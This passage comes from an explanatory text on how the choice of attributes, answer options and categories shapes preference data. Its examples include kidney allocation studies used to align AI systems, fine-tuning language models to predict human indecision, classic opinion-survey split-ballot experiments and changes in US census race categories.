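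Freedman and colleagues then kept only the three most popular categories, because mentions dropped sharply from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. All eight categories in the table had more supporters than opponents, and attitude had no opponents. The cut-off therefore selected for how readily an attribute came to mind rather than how many people would support it. The researchers make this point about criminal record, which only nine people volunteered. They suggest that 30 might have said yes if asked about it directly, since few people think of crime when the subject is health policy.

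### Eight patients and 28 choices

The researchers also chose two levels for respondents to compare in each category. Age was either 30 or 70. Health behaviour before diagnosis was either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. General health was either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Combining these levels gives eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs.

A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose who should receive a single kidney. This was a forced choice. Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each profile had its own score:

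| Age | Drinks | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
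| 70 | 5 a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These scores are exponentials of the scores in the earlier formula, so the chance that a respondent picks one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. For the young heavy drinker against the older light drinker, both otherwise healthy, this gives 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

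Respondents penalised heavy drinking more than skin cancer, but that comparison depends on the level chosen for each attribute. Five drinks a day is a lot, while a cancer in remission may never return. Freedman and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for other examples, such as drinking soda or a skin cancer that is still active. Similarly, an age gap of 40 years slightly outweighed the gap in drinking, but drinking might have outweighed the gap between patients aged 50 and 60.

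### Breaking ties in a simulated exchange

The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. If several solutions reach this number, it chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues ran this program and the ordinary one 20 times each, over five simulated years of daily matching.

Both programs matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered the exchange. The ordinary program matched every profile at about the same rate, while the adapted program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the difference between the programs was in pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O.

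The researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the results barely changed. The exact trade-off weights therefore hardly matter in this use, but the order of the profiles does. The program turns even the 60–40 preference for the young heavy drinker over the older light drinker into a fixed priority, as the Moral Machine voting system did with weak preferences. A modest change to the levels could have reversed that priority.

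Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, criticised the single set of scores for hiding disagreement among the 289 respondents. The revised method fits a probability distribution for the weights on age, drinking and cancer to the respondents' answers. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. In simulations, recipients ranked higher on average in these drawn orderings than under the single set of scores, and the number of matches did not fall. The method represents disagreement about how much each attribute should count, but only for the three attributes that passed the cut-off.

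### What interviews add to the list

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. The interviewers began with open questions about which patient attributes should and should not count, and only then asked about others from a list. Participants next compared pairs of patients and explained their choices aloud.

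Almost all the participants brought up age early and without prompting, so age would probably have been on Freedman and colleagues' list even without the example in the instructions. But eight participants used age as a proxy for life expectancy, which was in a category that missed the cut-off. So some of the weight that the 289 respondents appeared to give youth probably reflects concern for life expectancy, as in the earlier kidney example.

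The interviews also lend some support to the caveat about criminal record. Six of the 20 participants thought a history of crime, mainly serious violent crime, could count. Twelve gave reasons for considering dependents, which only 18 of the 100 open-ended respondents had suggested. The sample is too small to estimate how common these views are, but the gap is what one would expect if many people support attributes they don't think of unaided.

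Work hours could also act as a proxy. Most participants thought the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count. But one of them hesitated over the work hours in a comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because they seemed to indicate quality of life, which the patient descriptions left out.

Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Three of them treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, so a patient with two children had no advantage over a patient with one. Some ignored small differences in waiting time. Others thought dependents mattered only when the patient or the dependents were young.

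A small calculation shows what a single weight does to a yes-or-no rule. Suppose that having any dependents adds 1 to a patient's score and further dependents add nothing. A respondent then favours a patient with one or two dependents over a patient with none 73% of the time, and chooses between one and two at random. If a survey includes equal numbers of these three pairs, a Bradley–Terry model with one weight per dependent settles on about 0.49:

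| Pair | Respondent's rule | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent against none | 73% | 62% |
| Two dependents against none | 73% | 73% |
| Two dependents against one | 50% | 62% |

The model wrongly shows the respondent preferring the larger family, and it understates how much the respondent prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with none. Collecting more answers would not correct either error. Adding a separate weight for "has any dependents" would correct both, but the analyst has to know to include it.

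Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their reasoning, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Keswani and colleagues see this as evidence that people partly work out their preferences during the conversation, which fits the view that respondents build specific preferences from more basic values.

### Choices that change on repetition

If people work out their answers on the spot, they may answer differently another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by inviting people to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

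On pairs designed to divide opinion, participants departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time, compared with about 1% or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The highest possible rate is 50%, because a person's usual choice is the one they make more often. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

Participants do not seem to have changed their answers through carelessness. On all three divisive pairs in the larger study, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Changes were also more common when a participant's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Repeating a question can therefore reveal a near-tie that a single forced choice would record as a preference.

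Some people's weights also appear to shift over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions and described each patient by eight attributes. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients 6–20% of the time, and more often when some attributes favoured one patient and others favoured the other. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. Each participant's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

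These changes affected the AI models trained on the answers. The researchers grouped participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. For each participant, they trained a neural network with a Bradley–Terry output on some of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group usually got worse over time.

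It is harder to decide what a developer should do about this. People in the stable group relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have settled on what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have become tired, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and also need to ask for their reasons.

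The attribute lists also changed between studies. Boerstler and colleagues' first study included dependents and criminal record, which had missed Freedman and colleagues' cut-off, and replaced age with the years of life a patient would gain. This corrects one omission, but it also means that the weights from the different studies are not directly comparable.

### What a coin flip means

None of these repeated-choice studies let participants decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared kidney choices with and without that option. The study used 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

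The second group chose the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. The researchers then checked two common ways of handling such answers by comparing the share of votes for the more popular patient in each pair:

| Group and counting rule | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83.4% |
| Could flip a coin, coin flips dropped | 88.7% |
| Could flip a coin, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77.3% |

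Neither rule reproduces the result from the group that had to choose, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. These respondents broke ties more uniformly than chance would, but less uniformly than the people who wanted self-driving cars to treat men and women equally.

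One reason is that a coin flip can mean several things. A respondent may find the patients too similar to separate, or think that both deserve the kidney, or that neither does. Or each patient may be better in some respect, and the respondent may be unwilling to weigh those advantages against each other. McElfresh and colleagues wrote a model for each of these meanings. In every model, each answer has a score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three answers.

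When the reason is similarity, the score for choosing A is A's total value minus B's, the score for choosing B is the reverse, and the coin has a fixed score λ. Writing d for the difference in total value,

P(coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

With λ = 1, the probability of a coin flip is 58% when the patients have equal value and 27% when d is 2.

When the reason is conflict, the score for choosing A is instead A's advantage on the attribute where A compares worst. Suppose A is ahead by 5 on age and behind by 1 on dependents. The total difference is 4, so the similarity model predicts a coin flip only 5% of the time. The conflict model scores A at −1 and B at −5, so it predicts a coin flip 88% of the time.

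Breaking a tie by a small difference in score goes against few people's wishes if respondents choose a coin flip because the patients seem similar, but it makes a trade-off they declined to make if they choose it because considerations conflict. A single coin-flip button does not distinguish these reasons, so a survey needs separate options for indecision if the difference matters.

### Fine-tuning with and without the coin flip

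Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, examined whether language models pick up this kind of indecision. They first tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on kidney choices with a coin-flip option. The models rarely chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the rate of indecision for some models, but none became nearly as indecisive as people.

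They then trained four smaller open models on data that McElfresh and colleagues had collected in a second survey. The dataset has a strict version, in which respondents had to choose a patient, and an indecisive version, which adds the coin flip. Different people answered each version. For each version, Dickerson and colleagues used the choices of 132 respondents, who each judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

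The table shows how often each model predicted the respondent's answer. The two versions are not directly comparable, because guessing among three answers is harder than guessing between two.

| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
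| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

Before training, none of the four models ever chose the coin flip, although it was available. After training on answers that included coin flips, all four chose it for a substantial share of pairs. This is direct evidence that the answers a survey permits can affect what a model learns to choose. The strict version contains no examples of declining to choose, so a model can't learn from it when people would decline.

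However, the trained models often flipped the coin for the wrong pairs. More than 60% of their coin flips fell on pairs where the respondent had picked a patient, and they picked a patient in more than 75% of the pairs where the respondent had flipped the coin. These figures may be little better than chance. If people chose the coin about 30% of the time, as in McElfresh and colleagues' smaller survey, a model that flipped coins at random would misplace about 70% of them. The models had apparently learned that people sometimes decline to choose, but not much about when they do so.

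The task is difficult partly because a pooled model has to predict many people's answers without knowing whose comes next. Two respondents may see the same pair and disagree about whether to flip a coin. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 20 choices from one person at a time. It predicted that person's other 20 answers, including coin flips, with 76% accuracy. Adding the same 20 choices to the prompts of larger language models improved their accuracy little or reduced it. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 47.5% to 44.5%. The choices therefore contained useful information about each person's values that the language models did not use effectively.

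## Lists of values in opinion surveys

Pollsters studied the effects of answer lists long before anyone trained AI on survey data. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to versions of a question that differ in one feature, then compare the answers. Some of the best-known experiments changed only the list of answers to questions about broad values, such as what children should learn or what a country should aim for. These experiments show whether the effects found in car and kidney dilemmas also occur in ordinary opinion questions.

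### Choosing from a list and answering freely

In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared two versions of a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. The closed version offered five answers: to obey, to be well liked or popular, to think for themselves, to work hard, and to help others when they need help. In the open version, people answered in their own words. According to *other problems with polls*, an introductory psychology text, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from the list, but only 4.6% of open answers mentioned it.

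Other surveys that use the list also produce high figures for thinking for oneself. Demo Memo (2021) reports that it came first in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in both 1986 (51.2%) and 2018 (41.6%). But honesty is not among the list's five answers, so anyone who would have chosen it has to pick something else, and repeating the question cannot reveal this. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports that when the same survey offered parents 13 qualities in 1980, 66.1% put honesty in their top three, more than chose any other quality.

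A list can also remind people of things they value but would not have thought of in the moment, and it shows them that an abstract aim is an acceptable answer. Without a list, people might assume the interviewer wants something concrete, such as reading or good manners.

Free answers have the opposite weakness, because people tend not to mention what they take for granted. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Parents Mean by "Think for Yourself"* reports that nearly all parents want their children to think for themselves, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. So the 4.6% figure greatly underestimates how many people hold the value. The 61.5% figure probably overestimates how many would put it first if they considered every possible answer.

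A second experiment by Schuman and Presser gives a better idea of where answers go when a list omits them. They asked what people would most prefer in a job, again with and without a list. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report the results:

| Answer on the list | Chose it from the list | Gave a comparable free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
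| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |

Nearly 60% of the free answers fitted none of the five categories. The most common were satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%), pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). The two groups should have held similar views, and the shares for income and job security barely differed, so most people whose preferred answer was missing from the list must have chosen accomplishment or advancement. The two answers about enjoying work total 32.4%, which could account for most of the 38-point gap for accomplishment. In a model fitted to the list answers, the weight on accomplishment would then include the appeal of simply liking one's job, much as the learned weight on age included concern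 for life years in the kidney example.

Schuman and Presser tried to fix the list by rebuilding it from the free answers. The new version still covered only 58% of what people said in the open version, and the categories common to both versions received different shares of answers.

Kalton and Schuman say that experienced analysts know not to take such percentages too seriously and instead compare groups, assuming that the effects of the question cancel out. That assumption sometimes fails. In the first job experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but free answers showed no such difference. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but there was no clear pattern in the free answers.

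None of this makes free answers the standard for judging lists. Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that well-built closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), warn that the wording of an open question can also steer people without the designer noticing. However, in an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that free answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

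The size of the gap probably depends on how readily an answer comes to mind. In a later experiment, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue mattered most in the 2008 US presidential election. The economy dominated the news that autumn, and 58% of voters chose it when it was on a list, compared with 35% when they had to volunteer an answer. That ratio is much smaller than the one for thinking for oneself. But 43% of the free answers were not on the list, while only 8% of the people who heard the list gave an answer outside it.

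Schuman and Presser recommend comparing open and closed versions when developing a new question about values. They also advise keeping some open questions in later surveys, because events can create categories that an old list lacks.

### Replacing one goal in a list of four

A dispute over a well-known measure of political values shows what can happen when a list stays fixed while circumstances change. From the mid-1970s, the Euro-Barometer, a twice-yearly survey of western European countries, asked people to pick the most important and second most important of four national goals:

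- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Researchers classified people who picked maintaining order and fighting rising prices as materialists, people who picked having more say in government and protecting free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as "mixed". The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used such data to argue that rich countries were becoming postmaterialist, as generations raised in prosperity replaced those who had lived through depression and war.

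Critics pointed out that the only economic goal on the list is about prices. In the early 1980s, inflation fell in much of western Europe while unemployment rose. A voter who cared most about jobs, then free speech, then having more say would pick free speech and more say, and count as a postmaterialist. If the list offered jobs instead of prices, the same voter would pick jobs and free speech, and count as mixed.

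For *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (1999), Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to a national sample in Canada in February 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. A random half received the standard list of goals, and the other half received one with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". About 700 people answered each version. Only 15% of those given the standard list chose prices as the most important goal, while 52% of the other group chose jobs.

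The change of item altered how many people counted as materialists. The team found the same pattern in western and eastern Germany:

| Survey | Materialists, prices on the list | Materialists, jobs on the list | Postmaterialists, prices on the list | Postmaterialists, jobs on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | 25% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
| Western Germany, 1996 | 30% | 42% | 16% | 7% |
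| Eastern Germany, 1996 | 35% | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 26% | 43% | 17% | 6% |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | 31% | 52% | 9% | 2% |

In the German versions, both items began with "fight against", followed by rising prices in one and rising unemployment in the other. The appeal of "creating" jobs over "fighting" prices therefore cannot on its own explain the result.

In the 1997 German surveys, interviewers also gave both lists to the same people, about 15 minutes apart. On average, 34% of respondents changed category between the two lists. Among western Germans who saw the prices version first, 69% of those it classified as postmaterialist were classified as mixed or materialist on the jobs version. Answers to the unchanged items also changed. Among western Germans who saw the jobs version first, 28% put maintaining order at the top of that list, and 44% put it at the top of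 the prices version.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent value shift since the early 1980s is an artefact of the list. In the same issue, Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, accepted that inflation influences people's answers but found that a substantial shift towards postmaterialism remained after they controlled for it. They also found that rising unemployment partly offset the effect of falling inflation, whereas the critics' earlier work had linked rising unemployment to more postmaterialism.

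The experiments took place within about two years, so they cannot measure a trend over two decades, which would take repeated surveys with both lists. Clarke and colleagues' own analysis of the German data gives some support to the idea that generations differ. After controls for the version of the list, economic concerns, education and income, the odds of being postmaterialist rather than materialist were still about 15 times as high for Germans aged 18 to 25 as for the oldest group. In Canada, however, the age differences were small and not statistically significant. A single survey also cannot show whether young people will keep their values as they age.

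The experiments show that the level of the index depends heavily on one item, so comparisons between years with different economic conditions are unreliable. The jobs version isn't neutral either. Among Canadians who worried more about inflation than unemployment, 28% were materialists on the prices version and 40% on the jobs version. Each group had only about 80 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that people tend to choose the jobs goal whatever their main economic worry. Offering both items would make the index less fragile, but the list would have three materialist goals and two postmaterialist ones, and the researchers would need a new rule for classifying people.

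Some Canadian respondents ignored the instructions and marked several goals as "most important", which Clarke and colleagues interpret as an attempt to say that the goals mattered equally.

### Ranking values and rating them

The four-goal index makes people rank. The alternative is to rate each goal separately, which lets a respondent call all of them very important. Suppose four parents rate obedience and independence in children from 1 to 5, and a researcher also works out which they would rank first:

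| Parent | Rating for obedience | Rating for independence | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | Obedience |
| B | 4 | 5 | Independence |
| C | 3 | 2 | Obedience |
| D | 2 | 3 | Independence |

In the ratings, parents who value obedience more also tend to value independence more, with a correlation of +0.6. In the rankings, the correlation is −1, because with two items, one can only move up if the other moves down.

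A longer list weakens this effect but does not remove it. Each respondent's ranks always add up to the same total, so the total has a variance of zero. If there are k items, each with variance v, and the average covariance between two items is c, then

k·v + k(k − 1)·c = 0, so c / v = −1 / (k − 1)

Because ranking one item higher pushes others lower, the average correlation between items is −1 for two items, −0.33 for four and −0.08 for thirteen, even if everybody ranks them at random. This makes it harder to check a ranked index by looking at how its items relate. Davis and Davenport, two other critics of the four-goal index, called it invalid partly because people's first and second choices seemed to be randomly related. Inglehart and Abramson replied that their criticism rested on unwarranted assumptions about how ranked answers should relate.

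Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ranking and rating in an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the results for parents. One group of 655 picked the three most desirable of 13 qualities and the best of those three, then picked the three least important and the least important of those. Another 318 rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

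Rankings and ratings put the values in almost the same average order, with a rank correlation of 0.966, and honesty came first in both. But the relationships between values were very different. The rankings produced a single scale from conformity (obedience, good manners, cleanliness) to self-direction (good judgement, responsibility, curiosity). The ratings produced two separate scales with a correlation of +0.678, so parents who rated one group of qualities highly tended to rate the other highly too.

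Parents who ranked obedience highly tended to rank curiosity lower, and the built-in correlation for 13 items is too weak to explain this by itself. But the rankings don't show whether these parents saw a conflict between the two or wanted both and put one slightly ahead.

Ratings can also be distorted, because some people give high marks to everything. Parents A and B in the example may care more about both qualities than C and D, or they may just use the top of the scale more freely. Researchers sometimes correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. In the example, that leaves each parent with +0.5 for one quality and −0.5 for the other, and the correlation returns to −1. The correction removes differences in how people use the scale, along with any real difference in how much they care overall.

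Alwin and Krosnick's experiment gives some reason to prefer rankings. Parents' occupation, education, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation along the scale from conformity to self-direction in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings. Alwin and Krosnick therefore found it hard to reject ranking in favour of rating. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argue that ratings are more valid. The 44% figure is also not decisive, since it measures how well background predicts the contrast between conformity and self-direction, and ranking forces everyone to express that contrast.

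In a survey about the qualities parents should teach, Pew Research Center (2014) used both approaches in turn. Respondents first marked every quality they considered important, then chose up to three as the most important:

| Quality | Marked as important | Chosen among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible | 93% | 55% |
| Hard work | 89% | 42% |
| Creativity | 72% | 11% |
| Obedience | 60% | 12% |
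| Religious faith | 53% | 30% |

Fewer people marked religious faith as important than any of the other 11 qualities on the list, but it came third in the final choice. More than half of those who valued faith put it in their top three, compared with about 15% of those who valued creativity. Asking people which qualities are important measures how widely they share a value, while asking them to choose measures how often they put it ahead of the others. A policy on allocating kidneys needs the second kind of information. A system that could serve several values at once also needs the first, which rankings alone would not provide.

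### Splitting an objective into parts

An experiment supports the earlier point about how a list divides its subject. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight attributes that belonged to three objectives. The objectives stayed the same, but the total number of attributes describing them varied from three to six. People consistently gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were split into more attributes.

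The effect appeared with several weighting methods. It was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options and the researchers inferred the weights than when people weighted each attribute separately. People also judge whole options in pairwise comparisons, so this method may reduce the effect somewhat but not eliminate it.

One explanation, which *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* turns into a model, is that people start by giving every entry equal weight and then adjust too little towards what they actually prefer. In a simple version, if a is the fraction of the adjustment they make,

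stated weight = (1 − a) × share of the entries + a × preferred weight

Suppose someone dividing weight among health, income and the environment wants the environment to have 20%, but starts from an equal split and moves only halfway to that figure. The environment's stated weight is then 0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 27%. If the designer splits the environment into air, water and wildlife, it has three of the five entries, and its stated weight rises to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If people first divide the weight among the three broad objectives and then divide the environment's share, the starting point is still 33% and the environment's total stays at about 27%.

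An analyst who knows a can work backwards from 40% to 20%. But that correction assumes that the person has a preferred weight for the environment that doesn't depend on any list, and Slovic and other psychologists question that assumption.

The levels of an attribute cause a similar problem. In this kind of measurement, a weight expresses how much it matters to move from an attribute's worst level to its best, so a wider gap should get more weight. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people do not adjust their weights enough when the gap changes. For example, the weight on age might be 2.0 when patients are 30 and 70, and fall only to 1.0 when they are 50 and 60. The gap has shrunk to a quarter, but the weight has only halved, so each year of age seems to count for 0.10 rather than 0.05. A model that applied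 0.10 per year to patients aged 30 and 70 would give age a weight of 4.0, twice the original.

### What respondents infer from a label

Respondents also react to what a question omits. The algebra of omitted attributes relied on the assumption that they fill in missing facts from what they know of the world. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested whether respondents do this and whether designers can prevent it.

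Their main example extends a study by the political scientists Tomz and Weeks, who asked whether people would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of the country's political system, the study told some respondents that the country was "a democracy" and others that it was "not a democracy". But many democracies are in Europe, so the label also changes people's beliefs about where the country is.

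Dafoe and colleagues propose that people update roughly according to Bayes' rule, using realistic beliefs about which features go together. Suppose respondents think 40% of democracies and 10% of other countries are in Europe. Labelling a country a democracy then raises their estimate of the chance that it is European by 30 percentage points. If being European reduces support for an attack by 20 points, the label reduces support by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points through location alone. The experiment's estimate of democracy's effect would include those 6 points.

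Designers can detect the problem using what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. They ask respondents about a background feature that the label should not affect, such as the country's location, and check whether the two groups answer differently. Across four survey experiments, the team found substantial evidence that people update their beliefs as the model predicts. The team also reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers had shown any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

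The team tested three remedies. One, asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract without thinking of real countries, did not work. Another, stating the background details, worked only for those details and others closely tied to them. Tomz and Weeks had already stated the country's trade, alliances and military strength, which earlier studies had left out, but readers could still make their own assumptions about its culture. Similarly, a kidney survey that states life expectancy should stop people from using age to guess it, but they may still use age to guess whether a patient has young children.

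The third remedy was to write a scenario in which chance decides the attribute of interest. A designer might describe a country that is a democracy only because a coup narrowly failed. Respondents can infer little from this about the country's location or wealth. This approach tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs, but Dafoe and colleagues note that it raises other issues. One likely drawback is that respondents judge an unusual country, so their answers may not apply to ordinary democracies.

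Whether such inferences are a problem depends on the purpose of the study. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish studies of how people respond to a description from studies of how much one fact matters when everything else stays the same. A campaign that wants to know how voters will react to the word "democracy" should not try to remove the associations voters have with it. Those associations become a problem when a researcher treats the answer as the weight people give to democracy itself, or when a developer applies that weight to cases where the other facts are known.

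## Race and ethnicity categories in the United States census

The United States has recorded race in every census since 1790, and officials have revised the categories many times. The census does not measure people's values, so it provides little evidence about trade-off weights, but it shows how much a category scheme can change a count when the people being counted stay the same. The census also shares steps with a value survey, since officials write a list of categories, respondents fit themselves to it, and staff or software turn the answers into numbers.

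### Categories since 1790

According to *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025), the first census counted free white men, free white women, other free people and slaves separately. Officials added "mulatto" in 1850 and "Chinese" in 1860, and used "quadroon" and "octoroon" only in 1890. In 1930 they told enumerators to record anyone with both white and Black ancestry as "Negro", however small the Black share. Enumerators usually decided a person's race themselves until 1960, when the Census Bureau began to let people fill in their own forms.

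Officials have moved people of Mexican origin between categories several times. The 1930 census counted "Mexican" as a race, but in 1940 officials told enumerators to count most Mexicans as white. In 1970 the bureau asked a sample of households about Hispanic origin, separately from race, and in 1980 it asked everyone. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards, issued its first rules on race and ethnicity in 1977. Census Counts (2014) traces those rules to the government's new duty to enforce civil rights laws.

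Consider someone born in Texas to parents from Mexico, who ticks "White" when asked for a race and writes "Mexican" wherever there is room. This person's official description depends on the year:

| Census or standard | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| 1930 | Mexican, unless the enumerator thought the person definitely white |
| 1940 | White |
| 1980 to 2010 | Hispanic by ethnicity, white by race |
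| 2020 | Hispanic by ethnicity, white and "Some Other Race" by race |
| Standard adopted in 2024 | Hispanic or Latino, and also white if the person ticks both boxes |
| Rule proposed for 2030 | None, because the bureau would not ask |

### Marking more than one race

Until 2000, the Census Bureau asked for a single race for each person, so people with parents of different races had to choose one. If they could not, the bureau used the father's race in 1970 and the mother's in 1980. A child with a white father and a Black mother could therefore be recorded as white in 1970 and Black in 1980.

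OMB revised its standard in 1997 to let people mark more than one race. It had also considered a single "multiracial" box, which would have recorded that a person had more than one race but not which ones. In the 2000 census, 6.8 million people, or 2.4% of the population, marked two or more races. Most of them presumably had the same ancestry in 1990, when the published tables had no group for people of more than one race.

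With six boxes, counting "Some Other Race", the new format allowed 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, or 126 once each was divided into Hispanic and non-Hispanic. Most users of the data wanted far fewer groups, so someone had to decide how to combine them. For civil rights enforcement, OMB told agencies in 2000 to count a person who marked white and one minority race as a member of the minority race. The same completed form could then count as multiracial in one table and Black in another.

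Death certificates in many states still recorded a single race while the census allowed several, so health statisticians had to put both in the same categories to calculate death rates. They used a national health survey that had let people name several races and then asked those who did which one described them best. This amounted to a bridge study, like those done when the classification of causes of death changes. People's choice of a main race varied with age, region and the particular combination of races, so splitting each multiracial group in half would have given wrong results.

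### How the multiracial population almost quadrupled

The number of people with two or more races rose 32% between 2000 and 2010, then about 276% between 2010 and 2020. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, gives the totals as 9 million in 2010 (2.9% of the population) and 33.8 million in 2020 (10.2%). If the number had grown by 32% again, the 2020 total would have been about 12 million.

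In 2020 the Census Bureau added a write-in line under the "White" and "Black" boxes, with examples such as German, Lebanese, Jamaican and Somali. It also kept up to 200 characters of each written answer, compared with 30 in 2010, and recorded up to six origins from each line instead of two.

The bureau then coded the responses. Coritz and Marks, in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates*, describe coding as assigning a number to each response, using a list that determines how the response appears in published tables. Under the 2020 rules, a person who ticked only "White" and wrote "Mexican" underneath received two codes, one for white and one for "Some Other Race", and was counted as multiracial. The bureau coded "Mexican" as "Some Other Race" because the federal standard treated it as an ethnicity, not a race.

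The published totals show how much that combination contributed:

| Combination | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White and Some Other Race | 1.7 million | 19.3 million |
| White and American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.4 million | 4.0 million |
| White and Black | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |
| White and Asian | 1.6 million | 2.7 million |
| All people with two or more races | 9.0 million | 33.8 million |

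The first row accounts for about 17.6 million of the 24.8 million increase, or 71%. Some of these people ticked both boxes themselves, but the totals combine them with people the coding rule reclassified.

In *The Multiracial Complication* (2024), the sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao concluded that the multiracial boom was largely a statistical illusion. They argued that the bureau's algorithm confused ancestry with identity by reclassifying people as multiracial if they marked one race but named an origin that the code list placed outside it. For example, a person who reports a grandparent from Argentina when asked about origins may still identify only as white.

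The bureau, by contrast, describes the same changes as improvements that give a fuller picture of how people identify. According to Contreras, it attributes a substantial share of the increase to design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change. The two sides therefore agree that method mattered a great deal, but disagree about whether the new figure is better than the old one.

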